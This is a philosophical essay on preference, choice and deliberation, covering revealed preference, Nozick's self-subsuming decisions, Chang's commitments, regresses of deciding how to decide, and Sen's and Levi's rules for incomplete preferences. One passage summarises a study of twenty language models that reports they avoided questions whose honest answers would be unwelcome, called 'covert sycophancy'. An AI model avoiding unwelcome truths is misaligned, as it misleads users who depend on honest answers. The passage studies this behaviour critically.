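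Ramsey also assumed that Ann understands the offers as the experimenter does. Donald Davidson dropped this assumption. An interpreter who starts from nothing has to work out what Ann's words mean, what she believes and what she prefers, all from the same evidence. Davidson thought the interpreter could do this only by supposing that she is largely consistent and largely right about what is in front of her. Otherwise the interpreter could explain away any remark or choice by crediting her with a strange enough belief.

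Fitting everything jointly therefore lets us find out what a person prefers, provided that the person is roughly rational. It doesn't rescue behaviourism, because beliefs still have to be fitted too. It also doesn't settle whether preferences cause choices. Davidson thought they do. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) he pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Sartre's student might love his mother and stay with her, but stay because he fears the Spanish camp. On Davidson's account, love is not the reason he stayed because it didn't cause him to stay.

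### What counts as the same option

A further problem is that whether someone's choices are consistent depends on how we describe the options. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. He likes big apples and would take the biggest at home, but he doesn't want to seem greedy. His choices break property alpha because he picks the medium apple from all three but not from the remaining two.

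A guest might leave an apple when it is the only fruit in the bowl, but take it when there is an orange beside it. His choices contradict each other if his options are "apple", "orange" and "nothing", but not if they are "take the last piece of fruit", "take an apple and leave an orange" and so on, because the option he refused in the first case was not available in the second.

The second description is fairer to him. But if every change in the menu produces new options, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can break the weak axiom. Arrow's theorem would still be true, but we could learn nothing about anyone from it. So economists need a rule for deciding which differences between options count. The natural rule is that a difference counts if the person cares about it, but applying that rule seems to require knowing the person's preferences before we have inferred them.

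Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, tries to avoid this. She accepts a "limited mentalism", in which economists must consider mental states when they describe a person's options but can still understand preference as behaviour. As Beck explains her proposal, the description must fit what the person believes about the available actions. It must also include any feature that would change the person's choice if they changed their mind about whether it was present. Described this way, Ann chose a dry walk without an umbrella over a dry walk with one, and Bea chose a wet walk over a sheltered one, so their choices differed. For the polite guest, the description must include "last piece of fruit", because he would take the apple if he thought there was more fruit in the kitchen.

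Beck replies that the person's preferences respond to exactly these features. Thoma's rule and the rule about what the person cares about therefore require the same information and differ only in name. I think he proves less than he needs, because an experimenter could apply Thoma's rule without any theory of motives, by changing what the guest believes about the kitchen and watching what he takes. But the experimenter would have to know that the guest now believes there is more fruit, and we usually work out what people believe partly from what we think they want.

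### Preferences nobody can act on

People also have preferences between things they will never get to choose between. Sartre's student would surely prefer his brother to be alive. A shopkeeper who posts goods before receiving payment prefers being paid to being cheated, but only the customer chooses between those outcomes. Her preference still affects what she does, because she decides whether to post the goods by comparing what the customer might do next. A theory that limits preferences to actual choices can't describe her decision.

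A behaviourist can answer that the shopkeeper *would* choose to be paid if the choice were hers. This answer works fairly well for the shopkeeper, since we can easily imagine her situation, but badly for the student, because we have no clear idea what it would be to choose whether his brother had died. We are confident about what he would choose only because we know how he feels about his brother's death.

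### States, roles and dispositions

Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. They point out that "revealed preference" can mean either a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence or a claim that no mental states lie behind the choices. The rule does not imply the claim, just as an archaeologist whose evidence consists of pots and pans can still have theories about the people who cooked with them.

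Their main argument starts from scientific practice. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions attribute preferences and beliefs to people, so economists should accept that these exist unless they have reason to doubt the theories. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because physicists also calculate with centres of mass, and nobody thinks that a planet's centre of mass is a hidden object inside it. Binmore could likewise say that economists calculate with utility without assuming it is something hidden inside a person.

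The polite guest gives them better support. He may take the smaller apple because he follows a rule of politeness, or because he wants his host to think well of him. Both explanations fit everything he does at the table, but his honest account of his reasons would be different in each case, and he might behave differently when nobody was watching. A behaviourist can treat the unwatched behaviour as more choices, but would find it harder to treat the guest's account of his reasons that way.

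Dietrich and List draw on *functionalism*, which identifies a state of mind by what it does. On their view, a preference is whatever combines with beliefs to move an agent to act, and they don't claim that it must be a conscious feeling. The philosopher of economics Don Ross interprets functionalism differently. Following Daniel Dennett, he treats beliefs and preferences as real patterns in how an agent behaves in its surroundings, and he doesn't expect to find a separate state in the head for each. Preferences on his view are real, as mentalists hold, but much closer to behaviour than they are for Dietrich and List.

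Guala thinks functionalism makes mentalism too easily true to be what economists are arguing about. He proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A disposition can have different causes on different occasions. In one of his examples, a man called Tony gets food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and refuses the next three he is offered. The first time his stomach turns, the second time he remembers the illness and decides against it, and the third time he refuses out of habit, but his preference is the same each time.

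Guala's other examples show why the causes still matter. In one, a buyer compares three cars two at a time on comfort, speed and price, and each time picks the car that is better on two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

A car buyer picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A three-member committee can produce the same cycle when it combines its members' rankings of job candidates by voting on two candidates at a time. Presenting the cars differently might end the buyer's cycle, but only a change in the voting rules would help the committee. Someone who knows only the pattern of choices can't tell which remedy to try.

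On Guala's account, a preference explains a choice, though not very deeply. A vase was fragile before anyone dropped it, and a disposition to stay could likewise exist before the student stayed, so the explanation need not be circular. But it leaves out how the disposition works. Guala recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Even a complete explanation would not settle whether the student ought to stay.

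### Twenty language models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to large language models, whose mental states are in dispute. The researchers use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether the models have experiences. They offered pairs of tasks to twenty models. In each trial, the model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then start on the chosen task.

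The researchers ran three experiments. In one, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. A language model wrote the other 20, working backwards from pieces the tested models had produced when free to write about anything. In the third, which used 180 pieces of professional work from fields such as finance and real estate, the researchers cut off each reply after about a paragraph or two without warning the model.

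Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of the same length. Nearly all models favoured the twenty specially written questions over every other kind. All twenty models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

Wang and colleagues also looked for cycles in the models' choices within sets of three questions. More capable models tended to produce fewer cycles (the correlation between cycling and a general capability index was −0.67). The models never faced three options at once, so the experiment could test transitivity but not property alpha.

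Some of the cycles had little to do with the tasks, because several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two professional tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. If each pair appears once, in random order, a model that always picks the first option produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. When the researchers left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for the questions weakened to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

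Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider intransitive choices incoherent whatever produces them. That is reasonable if the aim is only to describe the choices, but it is a poor basis for explaining them, as Guala's buyer and committee show. A model that always picks the first option has a stable disposition, but the disposition concerns positions, not tasks. Thoma's rule for describing options leads to a similar result. If we can credit the model with beliefs about the order, then "this question, shown first" and "this question, shown second" are different options, and both the cycle and the evidence that the model prefers one question to another disappear.

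The researchers also summarised each model's choices by giving every task a score. The larger the gap between two tasks' scores, the more likely the model was to choose the higher-scoring task. Because scores are numbers, they always form an order, even when the choices behind them cycle, so the researchers had to count cycles in the choices themselves. Binmore could accept the scores as a summary, but he would not say that a model chose a task because of its score.

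Wang and colleagues go further when they call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". The phrase suggests that the models avoid these truths because training has left them with a tendency to please users. The choices fit this explanation, but they would also fit an aversion to something else that questions with unwelcome answers share, and the researchers acknowledge that features they did not label could be responsible. A mentalist in Dietrich and List's sense would look for evidence beyond the choices, such as the models' internal workings.

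Rothbard's objection about constancy has less force here than it had against studies of shoppers, because the same trained model can answer every question without remembering the last one, though chance still affects each reply. The umbrella problem remains, since a model that avoids real-estate work may be disposed against the work itself or may represent it as work it would do badly. The experiment offered only definite tasks, so the choices can't separate these possibilities. Separating them by Ramsey's method would require gambles between tasks, and would work only if the models' choices between gambles were coherent enough to measure.

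## Does deciding give reasons their weight?

Sartre's student might later say that he stayed because his mother's need outweighed his country's. A mentalist would take him to mean that her need weighed more with him before he chose. A behaviourist would take him to mean only that he stayed. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick suggested a third possibility, that the student gave her need its greater weight in deciding, and that this weight was his reason for staying. If this is coherent, it refutes the second premise of the original argument, that a person can follow a ranking only if the ranking does not depend on that choice.

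Nozick was writing about free will. If earlier causes determine what people do, or if their actions happen at random, then people seem to be only places where things happen. He wanted an account in which reasons cause an action that nothing determined in advance. Selim Berker reconstructs the proposal in his lecture notes, *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019). Applied to the student, it has five steps.

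1. The student has reasons to stay and reasons to leave. It is not up to him whether his mother's dependence on him is a reason.
2. The reasons do not come with precise weights, so neither side yet outweighs the other.
3. In deciding, he gives them weights. Nozick wrote that the process "is not one of discovering . . . weights but of assigning them".
4. He accepts the reasons that now weigh more, and this causes him to stay. If he had decided to leave, the other reasons would have caused him to leave.
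5. The weights set a precedent for his later decisions.

Nozick did not think of the weights as exact quantities, but numbers make the last step easier to follow. Suppose that before the student decides, his mother's claim could have anywhere from half to twice the weight of his country's. By deciding to stay, he settles that her claim has more weight. A month later he gets another chance to leave on the same terms, and if he keeps to his weights, he refuses. If he could now do 50 percent more for his country, his mother's claim would have between two-thirds and four-thirds the weight of his country's, and he would have to decide again. If he could do three times as much, her claim would have at most two-thirds the weight of his country's, and he should go.

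Nozick compared such weights to legal precedents, which a court may overturn if it has a reason. The weights give the student a reason to stay the second time, which someone who first stayed because of a coin toss would lack. But Sartre asked about the student's first decision, which had no precedent to follow.

### Decisions that endorse themselves

If the student could just as well have assigned the opposite weights, his decision looks arbitrary. Nozick replied that a decision can be *self-subsuming*. The weights it assigns may fix a general principle that requires both taking the action and assigning those weights.

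For example, the student might decide to stay because he accepts the principle that people he is sure to help come before causes he may not affect. By that principle, he should also give his mother's claim more weight, because doing so is itself a way of helping someone he is sure to help. Some decisions fail this test. If he gives decisive weight to his mother's wishes, and she wants him not to be guided by them, then giving them that weight gives him a reason not to do so.

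The test excludes too little. The student could instead adopt the principle that the larger good comes first even when success is doubtful. He would then leave, and the principle would support giving his country's claim the greater weight. Berker asks how Nozick could handle conflicting self-subsuming decisions like these, and the many choices that are not self-subsuming. Ranking and choosing were consistent with each other whether the student stayed or left, and they remain so when each choice is paired with its principle. Each principle has authority over him only if he adopts it.

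Nozick came to share the doubt. He wrote of his "worries about terming this bestowal nonarbitrary and nonrandom" merely because it endorses itself, and he gave the proposal up. He considered instead actions that *track* rightness, which they can do even if earlier causes determined them. Roughly, a person's right action tracks rightness if he would not have done it had it been forbidden, and would have done it had it been required. On this account, the standard again exists before the decision. But it can't guide a choice between two permissible actions, such as donating to one good charity or another, and the student's two courses may well both be permissible. Nozick concluded that tracking value was good but was not free will.

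Berker has a separate worry about what causes the student to stay. If his mother's need causes it, then a student who was mistaken about her need could not have acted freely, because the need that was supposed to cause his choice would not exist. So the cause is more likely to be his *accepting* that her need weighs more. If nothing caused him to accept this, his free decision begins with an uncaused event. If his reasons caused him to accept it in the same free way, he must first have given those reasons their weights. He would have needed further reasons to do that, and so on without end.

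Berker wonders in passing whether only self-subsumption could stop this regress. It might, because a student who kept asking himself why he weighs things as he does could always answer with the same principle. But a student who had left could do the same with the rival principle. *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will* holds that agents themselves cause the orderings of the reasons for which they act, and that this can't be reduced to one event causing another. The regress then ends with the student, though we still don't know why he favoured one ordering.

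### What exists before the decision

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought Sartre's example counted against Sartre's own view. He argued in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that the student faces a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If the student's choice created these claims, he could end his agony at any moment by declaring one of them void, and he could also give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for ice cream.

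Strictly, this shows how the student must regard the two claims, and he could be wrong about them. Someone who mistakenly believed that both claims bound him would be just as torn. The point is still a serious problem for Sartre, who wants the student to feel the dilemma fully and also to recognise that he invents his own values. Sartre could reply that the student's earlier choices, over years of living as a devoted son, had made his mother's claim binding. That would explain why he can't drop it overnight. But if any of those earlier choices were difficult, one can ask what made the first difficult one hard.

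Nozick has an easier answer, because on his account the student decides only how much the claims weigh. Taylor allowed that someone might have to choose between two binding claims with nothing to settle which to follow. His objection would apply to Nozick only if the student could assign any weights he liked, since he could then give a claim so little weight that it hardly bound him. Nozick therefore needs limits like the "half to twice" in the example above. Those limits rank some options before anyone decides. For example, leaving ranks first if it would do three times as much good.

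In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American pragmatist John Dewey argued that even more happens before the decision. He thought people deliberate because they have too many preferences, and that it is a great error to suppose they have none until they choose. Conflicting habits and impulses block one another, so the person stops and tries out each course in imagination, where no mistake is final. The student might picture his mother's evenings alone, and then the crossing, the Spanish camp and the desk in London. Each picture strengthens some of his tendencies and weakens others. He chooses when he can imagine a course that no longer meets resistance. Dewey called choice "the emergence of a unified preference out of competing preferences".

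The unified preference and the choice arrive together, so neither can explain the other. The earlier preferences and the rehearsal explain both. For Dewey, a choice is unreasonable if one object fills the imagination and crowds out everything else. His example is Oliver Cromwell, who worked himself into fits of anger when he wanted to do things his conscience would not justify. A choice is reasonable if the person has fairly considered each competing tendency and found a course that includes all of them, even if in a changed form.

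This standard suits the student best while he can still join the resistance group near home, which would let him fight and look after his mother. Once the group has turned him away, either course leaves one attachment largely unsatisfied. Dewey can ask him to keep both in view, but that will not tell him which to favour. The philosopher Isaac Levi holds that the student can choose reasonably without first resolving the conflict. Dewey can grant Taylor that the dilemma exists before the choice, but he would find it harder to explain how a claim could bind a student who felt no pull towards it.

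The economist James Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), held that people do not bring complete utility functions to the market. They face genuine choices, which an observer can later describe "as if" each person had maximised some function, but the choosing itself generated that function. Buchanan inferred that even an omniscient planner could not reproduce the results of free trade by decree, because traders do not know what they will choose until they begin to trade.

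That inference resembles Sartre's move from "nobody can know" to "there is no fact". The traders' ignorance of their future choices does not show that there is nothing for an omniscient planner to know. To support the inference, Buchanan appeals to free will and assumes that nobody could know a free choice in advance. Many philosophers deny this assumption. Afriat's theorem also complicates his claim, because a person's purchases may fit many utility functions or none.

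Buchanan could answer Taylor that traders may have needs and obligations beforehand without having a complete ranking. But a function that forms through a person's choices can't have been the reason for the first of them. Buchanan was arguing against economists who define an efficient outcome without reference to trade and then treat the market as a means of reaching it, and he did not claim that the function was the reason for the first choice.

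### Reasons that a commitment creates

On Nozick's account, a decision gives weight to reasons a person already has. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the will can also create new reasons. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she imagines that a man called Harry needs a kidney. If Harry is the barista who makes your coffee, you have no special reason to give him one of yours. If you have committed yourself to Harry, you may have such a reason, and on her view you created it by willing his need to be a special reason for you.

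Chang distinguishes this kind of commitment from a promise. You can't promise Harry anything unless he is in some way aware of it, but you can commit yourself to him without his ever finding out. Your reason to keep a promise comes from a norm about promises that already existed, whereas Chang argues that a commitment itself gives you a reason.

Chang calls her view *hybrid voluntarism* because only some reasons come from the will. The rest are "given" to us, and when they don't settle what to do, we can create reasons through the will. In an earlier article, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), she used the view to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. She doubts that passive facts about their psychology can explain this difference, which seems to express who they are.

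Sartre's student fits this description if he can't compare staying with his mother to leaving. By committing himself to her, he makes her need an additional reason to stay, and staying now ranks above leaving. He can commit himself on Monday and act on the ranking on Tuesday. The ranking then doesn't depend on Tuesday's choice, so the account is not circular.

But it does depend on Monday's commitment, which no ranking supported. If he decided to make that commitment, Chang has to say that he could decide well even though neither option ranked higher. She accepts this consequence, since she holds that it may be perfectly rational to commit yourself to Harry and perfectly rational not to. In effect, she keeps the second premise of the original argument and rejects the first, that choosing well requires a ranking.

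One might object that people could then justify anything by committing themselves to it. Chang grants that someone can commit himself to serial murder, but she holds that willing creates reasons only when given reasons run out, and the given reasons against murder do not. The same restriction answers Taylor, because the claims of the student's mother and his country are given reasons that bind him before he commits himself to either.

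It is less clear how willing could create a reason at all. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that the power seems mysterious and argues that we can't adequately explain it by the rules of a practice, moral principles, or human interests or values. If a principle required people to give special help to those they had committed themselves to, for example, a commitment would give them reasons only in the way a promise does. It is also unclear how long the created reason lasts. Chang describes a commitment as a continuing state as well as an event, but a student who could cancel it at will would get little guidance from it when staying became hard.

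### What stops the regress

Whichever account is right, the student must also decide how long to deliberate and what method to use, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide. Dewey avoids the regress because, on his account, deliberation ends when a course of action meets no more resistance, without anyone having to decide to end it. This explains why people stop, but it doesn't answer Lin's question of what makes it *rational* to stop. Dewey himself warned that impulse can cut reflection short and that some people keep reflecting because they are afraid to decide.

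In 1949 the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress argument to attack the idea that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. That planning would also have to be intelligent, so it would need earlier planning, and so on. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress need not be a defect. Game theorists often assume that all the players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, and they can define this state of knowledge without mentioning infinity. Mongin asks whether a regress settles, meaning that a principle gives the same recommendation at every level from some point upwards.

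He and Bernard Walliser had studied this question in 1988 for optimisation, the principle of always choosing the best. His later article contains a simpler model of a firm. Suppose a baker should hire ten people if wages are low and six if they are high. Working out a rule costs money, and rules that can give more distinct answers cost more. The baker tries to choose the best rule, then the best rule for choosing a rule, and so on.

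| Level | Best rule if wages are low | Best rule if wages are high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hire ten | Hire six |
| 2 | Use the rule "always hire ten" | Use the rule "always hire six" |
| 3 | Use the rule "always use 'always hire ten'" | Use the rule "always use 'always hire six'" |

The baker's first rule is "hire ten if wages are low and six if they are high". Because it can give two answers, it costs more than a rule that always gives one. She would save money by using "always hire ten" when wages are low and "always hire six" when they are high. But the right choice between these simple rules depends on wages, so she needs a second rule with two possible answers, which also costs more than a rule with one. The same problem arises at every level. Mongin proves that, under his assumption about costs, the regress never settles unless the baker would hire the same number whatever the wage.

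He infers that optimising can sometimes be irrational, because the principle fails when people apply it to their own use of it. But in this example, if all the simple rules at a given level cost the same, the baker hires ten people when wages are low and six when they are high, however many levels she goes up, and only her rule changes. Mongin mentions that one could require the actions to settle instead of the rules, but he considers that less plausible. If only the actions had to settle, this regress would end immediately, though in other cases the cost of calculating could change the action too.

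The result also depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, as it does when the baker pays the people who do the calculations the same wage as everyone else. Mongin acknowledges that the regress would be quite different without this feature. The baker can also stop the regress by following a routine in which she optimises up to some level and above that always accepts the answer from the level below. But this is no longer optimisation, because she has stopped checking whether a higher level would give a better answer. Mongin presents all this as an argument, not as a proof that optimising is impossible.

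Mongin calls a principle *reflectively coherent* in a given case if a person reaches the same conclusion when they also apply the principle to how they applied it. Both of the student's self-subsuming principles seem to meet this condition. So reflective coherence may count against optimisation in the baker's case, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the student's two principles to the other.

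Lipman (1991) stops the regress differently in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. A woman might be offered a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. She knows the rule but not what the prize is worth. She could try to calculate the answer, or first buy a book of algorithms, but each way of reducing her uncertainty is a new option that she may be uncertain about too.

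Lipman proves that there is a complete list of options, one that includes every way a decision maker could reduce her uncertainty about anything on the list. He assumes some limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Adding one level of options after another, even infinitely often, is generally not enough, because she might plan a procedure that takes one step from each level and so belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore uses transfinite sequences to continue the construction beyond the first infinity, until it adds no new options.

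No higher level then remains, and the woman picks whatever she perceives as best. She doesn't have to think through the levels, because the theorist constructs the list. In Mongin's model each level leaves out its own cost, so the next level always has something to correct. With Lipman's list, she compares all the options at once, including the cost she perceives each to have. She may still be badly mistaken about which option is best, and no procedure on the list can remove all her uncertainty about that procedure.

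The regress stops for Lipman because the list is complete and because he assumes that people choose what they perceive as best. He defends the assumption by asking what else could explain a choice. A woman who has not worked out whether the number is prime may still have an impression of which option is better, and his model fits her well. It fits Sartre's student only if one of his two courses of action already seems better to him. If neither does, he could have the complete list and still not know which to choose.

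## Can a choice be rational without a ranking behind it?

Lipman's decision maker picks whatever seems best to her, but neither of the student's two courses seems best to him. According to the first premise of the original argument, a person who chooses A over B chooses well only if A ranks higher for her. If that is right, the student can't choose well whichever course he picks. Some philosophers and economists reject the premise. They think a reasonable person can have gaps in her preferences and still choose reasonably between options she hasn't ranked.

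### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for such gaps is the small-improvement argument, which lay behind the test with the student's ration card. It goes back to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 imagined a woman weighing her virtue against $1,000 and then against $1,500. In Ruth Chang's version, a graduate could become a corporate lawyer or a philosopher, and the law career then improves by $1,000. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, sets out the reasoning formally. In words, it runs like this:

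1. She prefers neither law to philosophy nor philosophy to law.
2. She prefers law with the extra $1,000 to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with the extra $1,000 to philosophy.
4. If she ranked law and philosophy equal, then by transitivity and step 2 she would prefer law with the extra $1,000 to philosophy.
5. So she does not rank them equal (from 3 and 4).
6. So her preferences are incomplete (from 1 and 5).

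Raleigh objects that the argument can also be run in reverse. Someone who assumes completeness will infer from step 1 that the person choosing ranks the two careers equal, and then from steps 2 and 3 that her preferences are not transitive. The example gives no reason to keep one principle and drop the other. Raleigh also mentions a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter, which suggests that most people would violate transitivity in such cases.

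The objection is less serious here than in the debate about completeness, because a ranking must be both complete and transitive. If the first three steps describe a reasonable person, she has no ranking, whether completeness or transitivity fails. Anyone who thinks reasonable people always have rankings must therefore deny that she can reasonably hold all three attitudes.

Donald Regan, whom Raleigh cites, denies it. In his view, a rational person in her position would judge only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain step 3. If she thinks law and philosophy are equally likely to be the better career, and by the same amount, then they look equally promising to her and $1,000 should decide between them. If it doesn't, her view of how promising they are is incomplete.

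Anderson (2016), in *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice*, defends the opposing position that people can compare any two options, which with some further assumptions implies that everything has its price. Many objections assume that a person has to judge how valuable two options are before she can compare them. Anderson treats preference as basic and derives value from it, so the graduate can prefer law or philosophy without a common measure of the two. But he grants that people can also refuse to compare. Being able to form a preference also doesn't mean already having one. If the graduate forms hers on the spot, we can still ask what made it a good one to form, which is what Sartre's student was asking.

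### Best options and unbeaten options

Amartya Sen proposed a rule for people with gaps. Write xRy for "x is at least as good as y", and xPy for "x is better than y", which holds when xRy is true and yRx is not. For an option x on a menu S:

- x is *best*, or optimal, if xRy for every y in S.
- x is *maximal* if there is no y in S such that yPx.

Sen (2017), in *Reason and Justice*, describes a maximal option as "an alternative that cannot be bettered". A person who settles for a maximal option is, in Sen's terms, *maximizing*, while a person who insists on a best option is *optimizing*.

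Every best option is maximal, because if x is at least as good as y, then y is not better than x. The reverse holds only if preferences are complete. Suppose the graduate's menu consists of law, law with the extra $1,000, and philosophy. She has no best option, since she can't compare philosophy with either version of law. Philosophy and the better-paid version of law are both maximal, but law at the original salary is not, because the better-paid version is better. So Sen's rule lets her choose either career, but if she chooses law, she must take the extra $1,000.

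On any finite menu, a person has at least one maximal option as long as her strict preferences contain no cycle. One can also describe her as if she were optimizing, by treating every gap in her preferences as a tie. The maximal options are then exactly the best ones. This makes calculation easier but misdescribes her attitudes, because someone with a real tie between law and philosophy would take the extra $1,000.

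### Deciding while the conflict remains

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi denied that a person always has a single ranking of their values. He argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values against one another, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal.

The graduate, for example, may accept several ways of weighing income against interesting work without having settled on one. An option is admissible if at least one of the weightings she accepts ranks no other available option above it. If she accepts two weightings, Levi requires her to accept all the averages between them.

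This rule is stricter than Sen's. To see how, add a third career and give all three some exaggerated scores.

| Option | Income | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| A, law | 10 | 0 |
| B, philosophy | 0 | 10 |
| C, legal publishing | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the graduate prefers one career to another only when it scores higher on both criteria. Neither A nor B beats C on both, so Sen's rule allows C.

To apply Levi's rule, let *w* be the weight of income and 1 − *w* the weight of interest, and suppose she accepts every value of *w* from 0 to 1. Then A scores 10*w*, B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C scores 4 whatever *w* is. Since *w* or 1 − *w* must be at least 1/2, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more for each value of *w*. No weighting makes C the best of the three, so Levi's rule excludes it.

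The same rule allows C if A or B is missing from the menu. C scores higher than A when *w* is below 0.4, and higher than B when *w* is above 0.6.

| Menu | Sen's rule allows | Levi's rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Both | Both |
| A, C | Both | Both |
| B, C | Both | Both |
| A, B, C | All three | A and B |

No relation between pairs of options can produce the last column. The graduate is willing to choose C from each pair that includes it. If she always chose the best options according to a relation of this kind, C would have to be at least as good as A and at least as good as B, so it would be a best option among the three. If she instead chose the maximal options, neither A nor B could be better than C, so C would be maximal among the three. Levi's rule satisfies property alpha but violates property beta, so no ranking fits these choices either.

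Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives a political case with the same structure. George and Tony must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and "cut and run" last, and Tony ranks them in the opposite order. If both value the phased withdrawal below the midpoint between their worst and best options, Levi's rule forbids the compromise and permits either extreme.

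Levi's rule forbids C because it is a poor compromise, though many people would find that odd, since C spares both men their worst outcome. If C scored 6 on each criterion, it would come first whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rule would allow it. This depends on including the averages. If the graduate accepted only the two extreme weightings, all income or all interest, even a career that scored 9 on both criteria would come second under each weighting. Levi defends including the averages by arguing that people who have not resolved a conflict should keep an open mind and not rule out any weighting that respects everything on which the conflicting views agree. Some of his allies, including Teddy Seidenfeld, accept the rest of his rule but do not always require the averages.

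A more serious worry is that Levi's rule can give a different answer when only the scale of the scores changes. If we replace every score with its square root, A scores about 3.2 and 0, B scores 0 and about 3.2, and C scores 2 and 2. The order of the careers on each criterion stays the same, so Sen's rule gives the same answer. But with equal weights C now scores 2, while A and B score about 1.6, so Levi's rule allows C. The case against C therefore depends on the claim that its 4 for interest lies less than halfway between law's 0 and philosophy's 10, and it is unclear what fact about the graduate would make that true.

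Sen's rule and Levi's rule agree when nothing is left to resolve. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues make this point in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* about people who accept several probabilities rather than several weightings. Once only one probability remains, both rules amount to maximising expected utility.

Levi also distinguishes an unresolved conflict from uncertainty about a fact, using an argument he adapts from the statistician Leonard Savage. If the graduate gave a probability of one half to each of two weightings being the true one, she could average them into a single weighting to choose by, and her conflict would be over. If it is not over, she can't be dividing her confidence between two claims, one of which is true. Levi concludes that judgments of this kind are neither true nor false. In Norton's terms, he thinks her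 case is like Einstein's clocks and not like Dalton's atoms.

### Is such a choice arbitrary?

If both law and philosophy are admissible, nothing in the graduate's preferences explains why she became a philosopher and not a lawyer. That would not matter if the two careers were tied, but she gives up income for interesting work, and as far as she can tell, her preferences don't settle whether the work makes up for the loss.

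The philosopher Michael Stocker argues that an option's own merits can justify choosing it, without any comparison, and this suggests a reply. The graduate can say that she chose philosophy because it is interesting, which is a reason to choose it but not a reason to choose it *over law*. By itself this would permit too much, since she could also justify taking law at the original salary because it is well paid, and she shouldn't take it when the firm is offering more. Sen's rule removes that option, so she has a reason for what she chose and no alternative that she would have preferred.

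Akshath Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), thinks this is not enough. He sets aside views like Stocker's and concludes that, if only comparisons can justify a choice, a person who has not compared her top options with each other has no justified choice until she does.

Sen had defended his rule with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves while trying to decide between two haystacks. In Sen's version, the ass can't compare the haystacks but prefers either of them to starving. Both haystacks are maximal, and "only an ass will wait for optimization". Jitendranath replies that the threat of starvation gives the ass a reason to rank the haystacks equal, so there is no gap in its ranking. This seems mistaken, because starvation is a reason to eat from one haystack or the other but has no bearing on how the two compare. If one haystack got an extra handful of hay and the ass still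 had no preference, the small-improvement argument would show that the gap remained, and the ass ought to eat anyway.

Jitendranath's main example is Sophie's choice. A guard in a Nazi camp makes a prisoner choose which of her two children will live. She can't rank the two outcomes, so both are maximal, and Sen's rule implies that she can justifiably choose either. Jitendranath finds this unacceptable because he takes a hard choice to be one in which no option is justified, and if this choice isn't hard, none is. But a choice can be hard because of what the person loses. In William Styron's novel, both children will die if Sophie refuses to choose. Sen's rule then forbids her to refuse and permits her to save either child, which is about as much as anyone could sensibly tell her. The rule doesn't imply that she should feel at ease with the result.

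Jitendranath also gives a proof, using a principle about adding an option to a menu. If a person has a justified choice from the original menu, and could justifiably choose between the new option and anything she might have chosen from that menu, then the principle says she still has a justified choice after the option is added. For instance, if a doctor has diagnosed tuberculosis and can decide between tuberculosis and COVID-19, she still has a justified diagnosis available when a nurse brings up COVID-19.

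Sen's rule always permits at least one option from a menu of two, because two options can't each be better than the other. We can then add options one at a time and use the principle to show that every finite menu has a justified choice. So Sen's rule and the principle together imply that hard choices, in Jitendranath's sense, do not exist.

He considers it more fundamental that they do exist, and thinks that denying this without decisive reasons begs the question. But he and Sen disagree about whether either option can be justified in a choice between two, such as Sophie's, and the proof assumes his answer. The principle about adding options matters only when preferences form a cycle, because only then can a finite menu lack a maximal option.

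### Cycles as indecision

Jitendranath is more lenient about cycles than about gaps. He holds that a person whose top preferences form a cycle may treat all the options in it as equally good and pick any of them.

In *Irrationality and Indecision*, Sandmann (2023) describes a student choosing a major. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. Jitendranath would let her pick any of the three, on the principle that if she could choose x from a menu, and could choose y from x and y alone, then she could choose y from the menu with y added. She could choose physics from physics and philosophy, and she could choose political science over physics, so she could choose political science from all three. The same argument, starting with a different pair, shows that she could choose physics or philosophy.

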